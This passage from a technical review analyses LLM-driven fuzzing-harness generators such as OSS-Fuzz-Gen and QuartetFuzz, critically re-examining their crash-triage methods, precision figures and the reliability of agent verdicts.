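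Maintainers' time is also limited. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about collaborating on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports, 58% never replied. They say 24% were receptive and 10% refused, though it isn't clear whether these percentages are of all 50 projects or only those that replied. The maintainers' main concern was that earlier automated tools had sent many false reports. This is good evidence that maintainers are tired of crashes caused by faulty harnesses, but weaker evidence that they don't want reports of a missing length check in a public function, because their complaints were about reports in which the harness was at fault.

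The case for keeping the crashes is strongest for public functions. A library's developers can't see every program that uses it, so correct use inside the project is weak evidence of correct use elsewhere. The check missing from `GetRoot` would be a single comparison. A maintainer could reply that callers should verify untrusted buffers. That is reasonable if the documentation makes it clear, but otherwise the crash has revealed at least a gap in the documentation.

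The chance that future code will trigger a crash in an internal function is a weaker reason to report it. Almost any internal function will fail if called wrongly enough, so this reason alone would justify reporting nearly every such crash. A comment or an assertion (a check that stops the program if an assumption is false) would warn the next developer without a vulnerability report. The library's developers can also best judge which internal assumptions are fragile, which supports the exemption for harnesses they write themselves.

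Counting only fixed bugs would also leave out some that developers have confirmed. Of the 27 vulnerabilities that Lin and colleagues reported, developers had confirmed 24 but fixed only nine by the time of writing. Eight of the unfixed ones were in deprecated OpenSSL functions.

### How the choice changes precision

CKGFuzzer labels doubtful crashes as misuse, including those caused by bad pointers that the library doesn't check. This rule is meant to keep false reports away from developers, and it makes sense for that purpose, but it also affects the measured precision.

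Xu and colleagues confirmed 11 of the 31 crashes that CKGFuzzer reported as bugs, a precision of 35%. They don't say how many of the 168 crashes labelled as misuse were ambiguous. Suppose that $a$ of them were missing checks, and that someone with a different rule would have reported them and counted them as real bugs. Precision would then be

$$\frac{11+a}{31+a}.$$

| Misuse crashes relabelled as bugs | Precision of the reports | Real bugs as a share of all 199 crashes |
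|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 6% |
| 17 (about a tenth) | 58% | 14% |
| 84 (half) | 83% | 48% |

The harnesses and crashes are identical in all three rows. The values of $a$ are invented, but the effect is similar for PromptFuzz, whose precision is 68% or 86% depending on whether its null-pointer crashes count as bugs in the library.

Manual review doesn't solve this problem if the reviewers use the same rule as the system. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of the misuse labels and agreed with all of them, they presumably also counted unchecked bad pointers as misuse. Their agreement is therefore evidence only that the model applied the rule correctly. Yet they count the unchecked string copy in LCMS as a real bug, although it is also a missing check. They might justify the difference on the grounds that a function can measure a string's length but can't test whether an arbitrary pointer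 is valid. That reason doesn't apply to null pointers, which a function can detect with one comparison.

NEXZZER has a similar rule, which affects its results even more. If NEXZZER passes an invalid pointer, such as null, and the library reads from it, the crash is labeled as misuse. This rule accounts for 2,639 crashes, about 36% of the total. Lin and colleagues counted 27 vulnerabilities, or 0.4% of all crashes. Blaming the library for every invalid pointer would raise that share to about 37%. Few people would blame the library every time, since it can't detect most invalid pointers and many of the crashes may involve the same missing check, but counting even some of these crashes as bugs would greatly increase the share.

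Comparisons between tools can mix several of these rules. Sheng and colleagues list false-positive rates of 93.96% for NEXZZER, 13.6% for PromptFuzz and 4.8% for their own system. The NEXZZER figure is the share of all crashes that its filter removed as misuse, 6,851 of 7,291. Of the 440 crashes left for manual review, 413 were also misuse, coincidentally almost the same percentage. The PromptFuzz figure counts null-pointer crashes as library bugs. The 4.8% is the share of submitted reports that maintainers rejected, two of 42, with 11 others still awaiting review.

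Even results for the same tool can differ widely. For Hopper, the older library fuzzer, Sheng and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 51% from its own paper. Lin and colleagues ran Hopper and found only seven vulnerabilities among the 2,899 crashes it had not labelled as misuse, a false-positive rate above 99%. The two evaluations used different libraries and may have counted duplicate crashes differently, so the labelling rule is probably only part of the reason for the gap. Studies would be easier to compare if they counted missing checks in public functions separately from both harness errors and confirmed vulnerabilities.

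## Checks made before fuzzing starts

Working out whether a crash is a real bug takes expert time, and experts don't always agree. Stopping faulty harnesses before they produce crashes would take less work. One way is to give the model rules for calling the library before asking it to write a harness. Another is to test the finished harness for mistakes before a long fuzzing run.

### Constraints derived from callers

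OSS-Fuzz-Gen's agents could already search a project's source code, but they had to decide for themselves what each function required. Amusuo and colleagues added a separate agent, the function analyzer, to work this out first. It lists the function's parameters and callers, studies how the callers build each argument, and looks for setup and cleanup calls that they have in common. It then writes a list of constraints, which are instructions for calling the function correctly. There are four kinds:

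| Kind of constraint | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input construction | Which functions create an argument, or whether the fuzzer's bytes can fill it directly | `crxLoadRaw` should initialise LibRaw's image structure |
| Variable constraints | Ranges, minimum buffer sizes, null pointers and string endings | A C string must end with a zero byte |
| Input relationships | How one argument depends on another | A length must match the size of its buffer |
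| Setup and teardown | Calls that must come before or after the target | `crxSetupImageData` must run before `crxDecodePlane` |

OSS-Fuzz-Gen passes this list to the agents that write the harness and those that analyse the results, so that their later suggestions don't break the rules. The extra agent costs about 2.4 cents per harness, compared with about 86 cents for the existing agents.

Amusuo and colleagues ran the system with and without constraints on the same 1,555 functions. They then had a model check about 900 harnesses from each configuration. The share that satisfied every constraint rose from 38.9% to 63.1%, even though the writing agents could read the source code in both cases. Crashes hardly fell, though:

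| Functions | Crashes without constraints | Crashes with constraints | Change | Change in spurious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 510 | 1,858 | 1,810 | −2.6% | −4.4% |
| Next 510 | 1,577 | 1,450 | −8.1% | −5.2% |
| Last 535 | 1,645 | 1,575 | −4.3% | −6.6% |
| All 1,555 | 5,080 | 4,835 | −4.8% | −5.4% |

The overall reduction comes from the total counts:

$$\frac{5{,}080-4{,}835}{5{,}080}\approx 4.8\%.$$

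Amusuo and colleagues give 15.0% in the total row of their table, but that is the sum of the three percentages above it. The coverage totals in that row, 62.3% and 61.4%, contain the same mistake. Average coverage was about 21% in both configurations, which suggests that crashes didn't fall simply because the harnesses ran less code.

The last column shows the change in crashes the system labelled spurious. Their share of all crashes fell from 70.5% to 70.1%, so someone reading the reports would have noticed almost no difference.

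### Why most of the crashes remained

Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining crashes by hand to find out why the constraints had so little effect. Twelve happened in other functions that the harness called, and four up to two levels below the target function. The function analyzer doesn't examine the code in either place. Three more came from incomplete constraints, and one from the coverage suggestion that broke a constraint.

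Harnesses could follow the rules much more often without crashing much less because the agent writes rules for one function, but a harness usually calls several. A harness could follow every rule for `crxDecodePlane` and still crash because it misuses the function that loads the image. Also, 37% of the harnesses still broke at least one of the agent's rules.

The sample is a weak guide to how much a wider analysis would help. Amusuo and colleagues chose ten crashes that the system had labelled spurious and ten it had labelled real. Constraints aren't supposed to prevent real crashes, so up to half the sample may not be failures of the method. The published breakdown doesn't separate the two groups.

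Amusuo and colleagues suggest looking up constraints for every function as the agent adds it to the harness, which would take more time and money. A developer could also avoid much of the problem by fuzzing from an entry point and steering the fuzzer towards the inner function, but every run would then execute all the code in between, which is slow when the function is deep in the program.

### QuartetFuzz's definition of a correct harness

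QuartetFuzz, which Sheng and colleagues released in May 2026, checks more of the harness, using four principles. One is Security Boundary Respect, the public-harness test from the previous section. The other three cover the harness's own logic, its use of the library, and its choice of target.

*Logic correctness* separates the harness's faults from the library's. Let $T_H(b_i)$ be the library calls that harness $H$ makes on input $b_i$, including their arguments, and let $\mathrm{Direct}$ mean repeating those calls in a fresh process without the harness. For any sequence of $N$ inputs, the principle requires

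$$\Bigl(\forall i:\ \neg\,\mathrm{crash}\bigl(\mathrm{Direct}(T_H(b_i))\bigr)\Bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,\mathrm{crash}\bigl(H(b_1);\dots;H(b_N)\bigr).$$

If the library calls are harmless on their own, the harness must run on all the inputs without crashing. For the harness, a memory leak also counts as a crash. A harness that copies its input for cJSON and never frees the copy breaks this rule, because the calls to cJSON are harmless and the leak comes from the harness.

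The formula misses faults that reach the library through an argument. If a harness passes libvpx a four-byte buffer with a stated length of 1,000 bytes, repeating the call in a fresh process will probably crash as well. The left-hand side is then false, so the harness satisfies the formula. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and use separate checks for such faults.

*API protocol compliance* concerns the order and completeness of calls. For each library function $f$, there is a set $L(P_f)$ of allowed sequences of related operations, such as initialisation, building arguments, checking results and cleanup. The principle requires

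$$T_H(b_i)\big|_{\mathrm{deps}(f)}\in L(P_f),$$

where the left side is the harness's sequence of calls with everything unrelated to $f$ removed. A harness that deletes a cJSON item twice, once directly and once through its parent object, fails this test. The difficulty is that few libraries document all the allowed sequences, so QuartetFuzz has to infer them.

*Entry-point adequacy* requires that each function receiving the fuzzer's bytes can reach the code of interest, and that the code it reaches includes operations that could corrupt memory. A function that only translates error codes into fixed messages would fail this check.

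None of these definitions can be computed exactly from source code, so QuartetFuzz replaces the first two with 16 narrower checks. One uses a model to check whether the harness contains its own copy of library code. This could catch invented helpers that the syntax-tree check for fabricated definitions would miss, but it relies on the model's judgement.

### The protocol report

Before QuartetFuzz writes a harness, an agent studies how to use the target. It reads the header file, the source code of two or three real callers, the internal functions the target depends on, and any tests or examples. It then writes a protocol report with eight entries, including initialisation, arguments, object lifetimes, return values and cleanup. Each entry gives a claim and the file and line that support it.

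Sheng and colleagues require this evidence so that the agent doesn't invent rules. The agent can still cite a real line for a wrong claim, but a person can at least look up the line.

Sheng and colleagues give the example of `createFromRules`, a function in the Unicode library ICU that builds a text converter from written rules. According to the report, the caller must first set a status variable to "no error", the function returns null on failure, and the caller must delete the returned object on success. They say this report helped the generator write a harness that exposed a memory error, in which a destructor freed uninitialised pointers after the matching constructor had returned early.

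These rules come partly from callers, as do the constraints in OSS-Fuzz-Gen. But the report also covers the calls around the target, where most of the crashes studied by Amusuo and colleagues happened.

### The danger score

QuartetFuzz starts from features, such as decoding a PNG image, instead of single functions. A model proposes five to ten features for a project, and an agent searches backwards through the callers of each feature's code for public functions that lead to it. The system then ranks the features with a danger score:

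$$\operatorname{danger}(f)=\sum_{g\in\mathrm{reachable}(f,20)}\frac{\operatorname{unsafe}(g)}{d(f,g)}.$$

The sum covers every function $g$ that $f$ can reach within 20 calls. $\operatorname{unsafe}(g)$ counts the pointer accesses and memory operations in $g$, such as `memcpy`, `malloc` and `free`, and $d(f,g)$ is the smallest number of calls needed to get from $f$ to $g$.

Suppose that `load_file` calls `read_header`, which contains 6 unsafe operations. `read_header` calls `decode_block`, which contains 10, and `decode_block` calls `copy_row`, which contains 9. The score for `load_file` is

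$$\frac{6}{1}+\frac{10}{2}+\frac{9}{3}=14.$$

A wrapper that only calls `load_file` reaches the same code one step later, so its score is $6/2+10/3+9/4\approx 8.6$. (The published formula doesn't explain how to count operations in $f$ itself, where the distance is zero. This example assumes that `load_file` has none.)

The score measures how many unsafe operations are nearby, not how risky each one is. A copy made after a length check counts as much as an unchecked one, and long functions tend to score higher than short ones. Sheng and colleagues recognise that ranking by score alone would favour large functions over simpler code that matters more for security, which is partly why a model chooses the candidates first. The choices are at least similar to those of human experts. In 35 of 40 cases where the prompt described a feature without naming a function, Claude Opus 4.6 selected the function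 that the human-written harness tests.

QuartetFuzz writes harnesses only for the five highest-ranked features. To see whether this misses bugs, Sheng and colleagues wrote 25 more harnesses for the features ranked sixth to tenth in five projects where harnesses for the top five had already found 10 bugs. They fuzzed each new harness for ten hours and found no new memory-safety errors, only two cases in which the library ran out of memory.

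This is good evidence that the ranking helps, but it doesn't show that the ranking "saturates the practically findable bug set". If one lower-ranked harness in ten could find a bug, there would still be about a 7% chance that 25 of them found none. All the runs also started without sample inputs, which makes deep code hard to reach and so favours a score that gives more weight to code near the entry point.

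### Testing the harness with hostile inputs

Once a harness compiles, the agent that wrote it tries to make it fail. The agent reads the code, picks the checks that the harness seems most likely to fail, and writes an input aimed at each one. To look for a leak, for example, it might write an input that makes the harness return early. Inputs like these can test 12 of the 16 checks. The other four require reading the code or searching the call graph.

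QuartetFuzz can run each input in two ways. The reach probe is the debugger check for whether execution gets to a chosen function, and the run probe uses AddressSanitizer and LeakSanitizer. The result determines what happens next:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The harness crashes, and the model blames the harness | Repair the harness |
| The harness crashes, and the model blames the library | Report a bug |
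| No crash, but execution misses the target | Repair the harness |
| No crash, and execution reaches the target | Accept this result and continue |

A few checks instead fail if the harness calls the target. For example, when an input is too short, the harness should return before calling the target.

After the probes, the system fuzzes the harness for ten minutes and measures its coverage. The agent can submit the harness only if it reaches the entry function and has line and branch coverage above zero.

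These tests can catch harnesses that compile and run but never call their targets. They are far less useful against harnesses that restrict their inputs too much. The harness with the 32-byte cap would pass both probes, because it reaches the target and doesn't crash. The agent also chooses which weaknesses to test, so it may not test for mistakes it made in the harness because it misunderstood the library.

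### Comparison with human-written harnesses

Sheng and colleagues compared QuartetFuzz with 100 human-written harnesses from 39 OSS-Fuzz projects. They removed each original harness from its project and asked QuartetFuzz to write a new one for the same function. They did the same with OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz, an academic generator from 2025. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had five attempts to build each harness. Each harness ran ten times, for ten minutes each time, without sample inputs.

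A harness counts as productive if it builds and covers at least one line or branch. The last row of the table shows average line coverage divided by the share of harnesses that were productive, because Sheng and colleagues counted failed harnesses as zero coverage in their average.

| Measure | Human-written | OSS-Fuzz-Gen | PromeFuzz | QuartetFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive harnesses | 100 | 64 | 74 | 96 |
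| Average line coverage | 17.7% | 10.8% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Average branch coverage | 17.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| Cost per harness | Not given | $2.43 | $1.98 | $1.65 |
| Line coverage of productive harnesses only | 17.7% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

QuartetFuzz matched the human-written harnesses on average, and in 72 of the 100 cases its line coverage was within two percentage points of theirs. It outperformed the other generators mostly because it produced more working harnesses. Among working harnesses, line coverage differed by less than two points, although each system succeeded on a somewhat different set of functions.

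The match with human-written harnesses calls for some caution. Sheng and colleagues chose harnesses that built cleanly, had stable coverage and didn't crash in a ten-minute run, which probably excluded some of the more difficult projects. The original harnesses are also public, so they may have been in Claude's training data. That would matter less for the comparison between generators, since all three used the same model. For that comparison, though, Sheng and colleagues had to modify both competing systems to accept the same inputs.

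The larger problem is that they scored this comparison on coverage, which they consider insufficient. They explain that they have no fully deterministic way to check their own principles. The comparison therefore shows that QuartetFuzz writes more working harnesses and that these run about as much code as human-written ones. It doesn't show that the harnesses use the libraries more correctly or find more bugs.

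### What each part contributes

Sheng and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the test on the same 100 functions.

| Version | Productive harnesses | Average line coverage | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| Without the probes | 84 | 16.9% | $1.04 |
| Without the protocol report | 83 | 16.2% | $1.35 |
| Without call-graph tools | 88 | 17.5% | $1.14 |
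| With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the generator | 89 | 17.5% | $1.64 |

Removing either the protocol report or the probes lost about a dozen harnesses. Without the report, the agent spent time rediscovering the same details, which used up part of the saving. Sheng and colleagues explain that the 12 harnesses lost without the probes compiled and ran but never reached their targets. This doesn't quite fit the definition of a productive harness, because a harness that runs some of the library's setup code has coverage above zero and should still count. Either these 12 ran none of the measured code, or the count was stricter than the definition.

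Giving the model the principles as a checklist did not work nearly as well. In that version, the model could read the source code and repair build errors but had no probes, protocol report or call-graph tools. The best of five models wrote 79 productive harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 76, fewer than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from adding checks that run the harness than from switching to a larger model.

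### An audit of 586 human-written harnesses

Sheng and colleagues applied the logic and protocol checks to 586 existing harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. Experienced developers had written most of the harnesses, and many had been running for years. This audit provides better evidence that the checks identify real faults, because the developers who maintain the code judged the findings. It took about ten minutes per harness and cost about $720 in total.

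It found 53 violations in 28 projects. Developers confirmed 45 of them and had fixed 35 by publication. Fourteen of the violations caused spurious crashes.

Of the 35 fixed cases, 29 involved the harness's own logic and 13 involved the protocol; seven involved both. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless call protocol mistakes the dominant failure of both human-written and model-written harnesses. The two kinds of mistake are also hard to tell apart. In a harness for the YAML library libyaml, a helper returned 1 for success, but its caller treated 1 as failure. Sheng and colleagues list this as a logic fault, while a blog post by FuzzingBrain, the QuartetFuzz team, presents it as a typical protocol violation.

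The libyaml harness was supposed to parse YAML, write it back out, and check that the result was the same. A missing exclamation mark made it stop after the first successful step, so the code that writes YAML never ran. Adding the exclamation mark raised the number of covered edges from 166 to 2,479. A one-character error in a harness for the font library HarfBuzz made it read the address of the fuzzer's input instead of the input itself. Both harnesses compiled and ran, and coverage still rose in the part of the libyaml harness that worked.

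Two repairs exposed bugs in the libraries. An OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order, so it never ran the encryption code it was meant to test. FuzzingBrain reports that after the repair, the fuzzer took only seconds to find an out-of-bounds stack read in OpenSSL's implementation of DES, an old encryption algorithm. The bug was more than 25 years old, and the OpenSSL developers have since fixed it. The other repair added a missing call to a harness for tidy-html5, which cleans up HTML, and exposed a memory leak in the library.

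FuzzingBrain argues that the DES bug survived because every harness that used this path made the same mistake. The audit doesn't establish this, but it shows that API misuse can hide a bug as well as cause a spurious crash.

We don't know how many faults the audit missed, and FuzzingBrain notes that a project with no reported violations isn't necessarily clean. The agent submitted a repair only if the new harness's coverage was at least as high as the original's in a 60-second run. After five failed attempts, it assumed that its diagnosis was wrong. But a correct repair can lower coverage, for example by removing an invalid call that triggered error-handling code. The developers never saw repairs like that, so the true number of violations may be higher.

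### OGHarn's tests of behaviour

A generator can also test a harness without understanding the library's documentation. Sherman and Nagy, in *No Harness, No Problem*, describe OGHarn, which doesn't use a language model. It reads the declarations in a C library's header files and builds a harness one call at a time. It usually begins with an initialisation function, adds one that accepts a file or buffer, and then adds functions that process the result. After each change, the harness has to pass three tests, which Sherman and Nagy call oracles:

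1. It compiles.
2. It processes a few valid and malformed sample files without crashing under sanitizers. Valid files must also produce no error messages.
3. Valid files run more of the library's code than malformed ones, and coverage differs between at least some of the valid files.

The third test uses coverage more informatively than a rule that coverage must rise. A harness that ignores its input will run the same code on every file and fail, however much setup code it runs. But the test could still pass a harness that loads an image and never processes its pixels.

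OGHarn produced 1,452 harnesses for 20 libraries. Sherman and Nagy fuzzed each harness in five one-hour runs and looked for signs of API misuse. They examined a harness by hand if at least 10% of inputs crashed, or if coverage stopped rising during either half of the run. They examined 38 harnesses and concluded that none misused the library. Two of these crashed frequently, one because of a real bug in the geometry library libGEOS, which checked the length of one argument but not another.

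This result doesn't rule out library misuse, because a harness that crashed on 5% of inputs would have escaped review. The bug reports are more convincing evidence that the harnesses used their libraries correctly. Longer runs found 41 new vulnerabilities, all of which developers confirmed, and Sherman and Nagy report no spurious crashes. On the same libraries, Hopper found 10 and the existing human-written harnesses found 11.

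Of the 38 harnesses, 36 had the opposite problem and stopped reaching new code early. Some called functions that do very little with their input. Others restricted the input, including a harness for the regular-expression library PCRE2 that always passed a string length of one. These harnesses broke no rules, but they were poor tests. Coverage was useful in the PCRE2 case because OGHarn used it to rank other harnesses, which passed full-length strings, higher.

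Neither study compares QuartetFuzz with OGHarn. OGHarn avoids the cost and errors of a language model, but it needs sample files and works only on C libraries. It also learns only the rules that matter when it runs those files. An argument that causes a crash only on rare values, as Lyu and colleagues found with zlib, might well pass its checks. QuartetFuzz could find such a rule in a comment or a header file, though it might also misread it.

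### When the rules are too strict

Amusuo and colleagues warn that constraints that prevent spurious crashes can also prevent real ones. Rules inferred from callers are the riskiest, because existing callers rarely use everything a library allows. If every caller passes 32 bytes or fewer, an agent may conclude that 32 is the limit and add a cap that hides an overflow. Likewise, a rule based on OpenSSL's unit tests might have excluded the combination of calls that exposed the library's integer overflow.

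Testing candidates by running them has a similar drawback. OGHarn discards any harness that crashes on a sample file. If a real bug in the library causes that crash, OGHarn will keep rejecting the harnesses that could reveal it.

Rules about setup and call order seem less dangerous than limits on values. They often let the fuzzer reach more code, as in the OpenSSL harness, whereas limits on values remove inputs. Some limits are still necessary, such as requiring a length to match its buffer. A generator could enforce those and treat limits inferred only from callers as optional, perhaps by writing one harness with the optional limits and one without. The evidence lines in QuartetFuzz's protocol reports would help separate the two kinds of limit.

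No one has measured how many real bugs the constraints in OSS-Fuzz-Gen prevented it from finding. With constraints, there were 52 fewer crashes (3.5%) that the system did not label as spurious. Some of the missing crashes may have been real bugs, but the labels are unreliable. A better experiment would generate harnesses with and without constraints for functions that contain known bugs, then count how many bugs each group triggered. Because constraints might hide real bugs, Amusuo and colleagues don't try to prevent every spurious crash with them. They use a second agent to examine the crashes that remain.

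## Checks made after a crash

Even a carefully checked harness can crash when the library has no bug, so a generator needs a way to triage, or sort, its crashes before maintainers see them. *PROMEFUZZ* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps of triage with a crash in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. The crash came from PromeFuzz, one of the two generators that Sheng and colleagues compared with QuartetFuzz.

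### One crash in libtiff

The harness reads an image's width and height from a TIFF file and allocates a buffer of that size. It then calls `TIFFReadRGBATileExt` to decode one tile, a rectangular piece of the image, into the buffer. On some files, the program crashes inside that function.

A fuzzer may save hundreds of such files, so triage usually starts with deduplication, which groups crashes that have the same cause. *GPTrace* (2026), which proposes using a language model for this step, notes that many existing methods compare stack traces. In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues matched crashes by the top three entries in the trace. This method can group unrelated crashes together when a harness calls its target directly, because the top three functions may then be the target, the harness and part of libFuzzer. A real bug in LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane` could be grouped with a spurious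 crash from a short buffer, and someone who examined only the spurious crash would discard both.

The next step is to find the root cause. Suppose the libtiff image is 10 by 10 pixels, but the file declares tiles of 64 by 64. Each decoded pixel takes four bytes, so the harness allocates 400 bytes, while a full tile needs 16,384. When the function arranges the rows of the tile, it moves the first one to an offset of 63 × 64 = 4,032 pixels, which is 16,128 bytes from the start of the buffer and far past its end.

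Once the cause is clear, the next step is to decide whether the harness or the library is at fault. PromeFuzz gives a language model the harness, the crash report and the relevant source code, and uses it to classify the crash as a library bug or API misuse. The model classified this crash as misuse because libtiff requires a buffer large enough for a tile, so triage can stop.

If the harness had allocated a full tile and the function had still written outside it, three steps would remain. The first is to check whether the crash can be triggered through the project's entry points. It probably could be here, because the function is public and the tile size comes from the file. The second is to reproduce the crash outside the original harness, for example by opening the same file in an image converter that uses libtiff. The third is to write the report. FuzzingBrain recommends that every submission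 include the root cause and a fix, because a sanitizer trace alone is not enough.

### OSS-Fuzz-Gen's crash validation agent

Amusuo and colleagues automated the feasibility step in OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Their crash validation agent runs only on crashes that the crash analyzer has already attributed to the program. It receives the stack trace, the crash log and the crash analyzer's account of the root cause, and it can search the project's source code. Its prompt gives it five steps:

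1. Find the function and the line that crashed.
2. Work out which input conditions caused the crash.
3. Find out how real callers build those inputs.
4. Decide whether the callers' checks would have prevented the crash.
5. Give a verdict, with source code as evidence.

The agent costs about 5.6 cents per harness. Amusuo and colleagues ran it on the crashes from all three groups of functions in their benchmark:

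| Functions | Crashes attributed to the program | Judged infeasible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 510 | 1,092 | 626 | 57.3% |
| Next 510 | 840 | 548 | 65.2% |
| Last 535 | 853 | 522 | 61.2% |
| All 1,555 | 2,785 | 1,696 | 60.9% |

These counts don't match the crash totals elsewhere in the study, so the 60.9% can't be converted into a share of all crashes. Still, a person reviewing the reports would have had fewer than half as many to read. Constraints on the harness reduced crashes by only about 5%.

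The filtering rate doesn't measure accuracy, though, since a filter that discarded every crash would have a rate of 100%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 crashes are real bugs, and two filters each discard 610 crashes, a filtering rate of 61%. If the first discards only spurious crashes, all 100 bugs remain among the 390 reports, a precision of 26%. If the second discards crashes at random, about 39 bugs remain, and precision stays at 10%.

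### How reliable the verdicts are

To judge the agent's accuracy, Amusuo and colleagues picked 20 of its analyses at random and reviewed them by hand. They considered ten reliable, meaning that the agent had followed the steps and supported its claims with source code. The other ten had these problems:

| Problem | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Wrong location for the crash | 5 |
| Some callers not considered | 2 |
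| Wrong root cause | 1 |
| Wrong conditions for the crash | 1 |
| Wrong conclusion about the callers' checks | 1 |

With a sample of 20, the true share of reliable analyses could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. An unreliable analysis can still lead to a correct verdict. If most crashes are spurious, an agent that answers "infeasible" for a bad reason will usually be right.

Most of the errors in location and root cause began with the crash analyzer. It sometimes misinterpreted the crash or left out part of the sequence of events, and the validation agent filled the gap with assumptions. Improving the validation agent alone would not remove these errors. Amusuo and colleagues suggest that agents could give less weight to earlier results that seem uncertain, and could use tools that list a function's callers systematically, though such tools are often imprecise.

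The study doesn't establish how many real bugs the agent discarded. Four of the ten reliable analyses concerned real bugs, but the published results don't separate the 20 analyses by verdict. Even if only 1% of the 1,696 discarded crashes came from real bugs, the agent would have thrown away about 17 real crashes. Some of those might be duplicates, but OSS-Fuzz-Gen's project page listed only 30 new bugs in total. Reviewers would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen discards and find no real bugs to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the discards came from real bugs.

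Wrongly discarding a crash can also make the harness worse. When the agent judges a crash infeasible, it recommends a change to the harness, and OSS-Fuzz-Gen passes the recommendation to the enhancer, the agent that revises harnesses in the next cycle. If the verdict is wrong, the revised harness may no longer be able to trigger the bug. A change like the 32-byte cap on `read_tag`'s input could result.

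### Why consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Amusuo and colleagues also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. It gave the same verdict all three times for 137 of them, or 68%. It called 130 of these crashes infeasible and 6 feasible, which leaves one case missing or miscounted. Amusuo and colleagues treat this result as a measure of accuracy, citing research in which consistent answers from language models tended to be correct.

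That correlation may hold in general, but here the agent mostly repeated one answer. An agent that called every crash infeasible would be perfectly consistent and would miss every bug. In the roughly 64 cases with mixed verdicts, the agent must have answered "infeasible" once or twice out of three. Overall, it therefore gave that answer in between 76% and 86% of the runs. If it had answered "infeasible" at random with probability $p$, without looking at the crash, all three verdicts would have agreed with probability

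$$p^3+(1-p)^3.$$

This is about 45% when $p$ is 0.76 and 64% when $p$ is 0.86. The observed 68% is higher than both, so the verdicts probably depend on the crash, but the improvement over chance could be small. The share of "infeasible" verdicts was also well above the 61% in the main experiment, and the study doesn't explain why.

The results from the two samples are also hard to reconcile. At least 4 of the 20 crashes in the manual review were real bugs. Even allowing for the small sample, this suggests that 6% or more of the crashes the agent examined were real, or at least 12 in 200. The agent consistently recognised only 6 as feasible. The samples may have differed by chance, or real bugs may often receive different verdicts in different runs. In that case, a system that runs the agent once would discard some real bugs largely by chance.

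Amusuo and colleagues examined ten of the inconsistent cases. Five resulted from different assumptions about how people use the software. In one of these, the agent first called the crash feasible because a user could set a variable to zero, then infeasible because it assumed no user would. Four cases involved disagreement about whether the crashing function was reachable, and one involved disagreement about the root cause. FuzzingBrain reports a similar problem with models that judge whether a harness may call an internal function. The models gave different reasons on each run and tended to reject anything that looked internal, so a senior reviewer decides borderline cases.

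Amusuo and colleagues also repeated the test with a shorter prompt that stated the task but omitted the steps, and the results differed in 60% of cases. If that figure refers to the verdicts, the shorter prompt must have produced many more "feasible" answers than the detailed one. The agent averaged 6.9 tool calls with the detailed prompt and 6.2 with the shorter one, so the steps didn't make it investigate much more. No one checked which prompt led to correct answers more often.

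### Triage in PromeFuzz and CKGFuzzer

PromeFuzz uses its triage results to improve later harnesses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a harness for the XML library pugixml passed `set_value` a string that did not end with a zero byte, and `set_value` read past the end of it. After analysing the crash, PromeFuzz recorded the rule that the value must end with a zero byte and gave the model that rule for its next harness. The libtiff crash could produce a similar rule about buffer size. A mistaken rule could hide a real bug, as with the rules that OSS-Fuzz-Gen derives from callers.

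Sheng and colleagues report that triage raised PromeFuzz's precision from 2.7% to 89.7%. Liu and colleagues give the same 89.7% in their conference presentation but don't include the 2.7%, so we have only Sheng and colleagues' account of the size of the improvement. Sheng and colleagues base the final figure on 29 crashes, which means that 26 were real and 3 were not. If the same 26 crashes made up 2.7% of those before triage, there were originally about 960, and PromeFuzz discarded about 930. The 89.7% covers only the 29 crashes it kept, so we don't know how many of the discarded ones were real.

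Xu and colleagues checked a sample of the crashes that CKGFuzzer discarded, but it included only about 17 of the 168 that their model had attributed to misuse. They found no errors, but with so small a sample, up to about 16% of the 168, or 27 crashes, could plausibly have come from real bugs. That is more than twice the 11 bugs they confirmed.

Even a confirmed bug can turn out to be a false positive. Liu and colleagues give an example from a PromptFuzz-generated harness for the packet-capture library libpcap. They present it alongside the documentation for `pcap_create`, which requires callers to supply an error buffer of a minimum size. Counts of confirmed bugs may therefore include a few false positives.

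### QuartetFuzz's results in real projects

Sheng and colleagues tested QuartetFuzz's triage by reporting its findings to maintainers. They deployed the system on 23 projects, mostly in C and C++, and generated five harnesses for each, 115 in total. The probes and the ten-minute trial runs produced 81 crashes. The model attributed 44 to the harness and the other 37 to the library. The system repaired the faulty harnesses without reporting those 44 crashes.

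Sheng and colleagues then returned to 14 harnesses in four projects that hadn't crashed and gave them better starting inputs. This produced five more bugs, for a total of 42 reports:

| Projects | Fixed | Confirmed, not yet fixed | Awaiting review | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 collaborating or requested by the sponsor | 16 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| 11 others | 4 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
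| All 23 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 42 |

Twenty-nine bugs were confirmed or fixed, which is a strong result, and three received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. A sponsor also independently reviewed the bugs from the collaborating projects and paid a $120,000 bounty. These confirmations and the sponsor's review are much better evidence than a model's assessment of its own crashes.

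However, the 4.8% false-positive rate that Sheng and colleagues report is too favourable, because it treats the 11 reports awaiting review as real bugs. Counting only the reports that maintainers had resolved, the rate is

$$\frac{2}{20+9+2}=\frac{2}{31}\approx 6.5\%.$$

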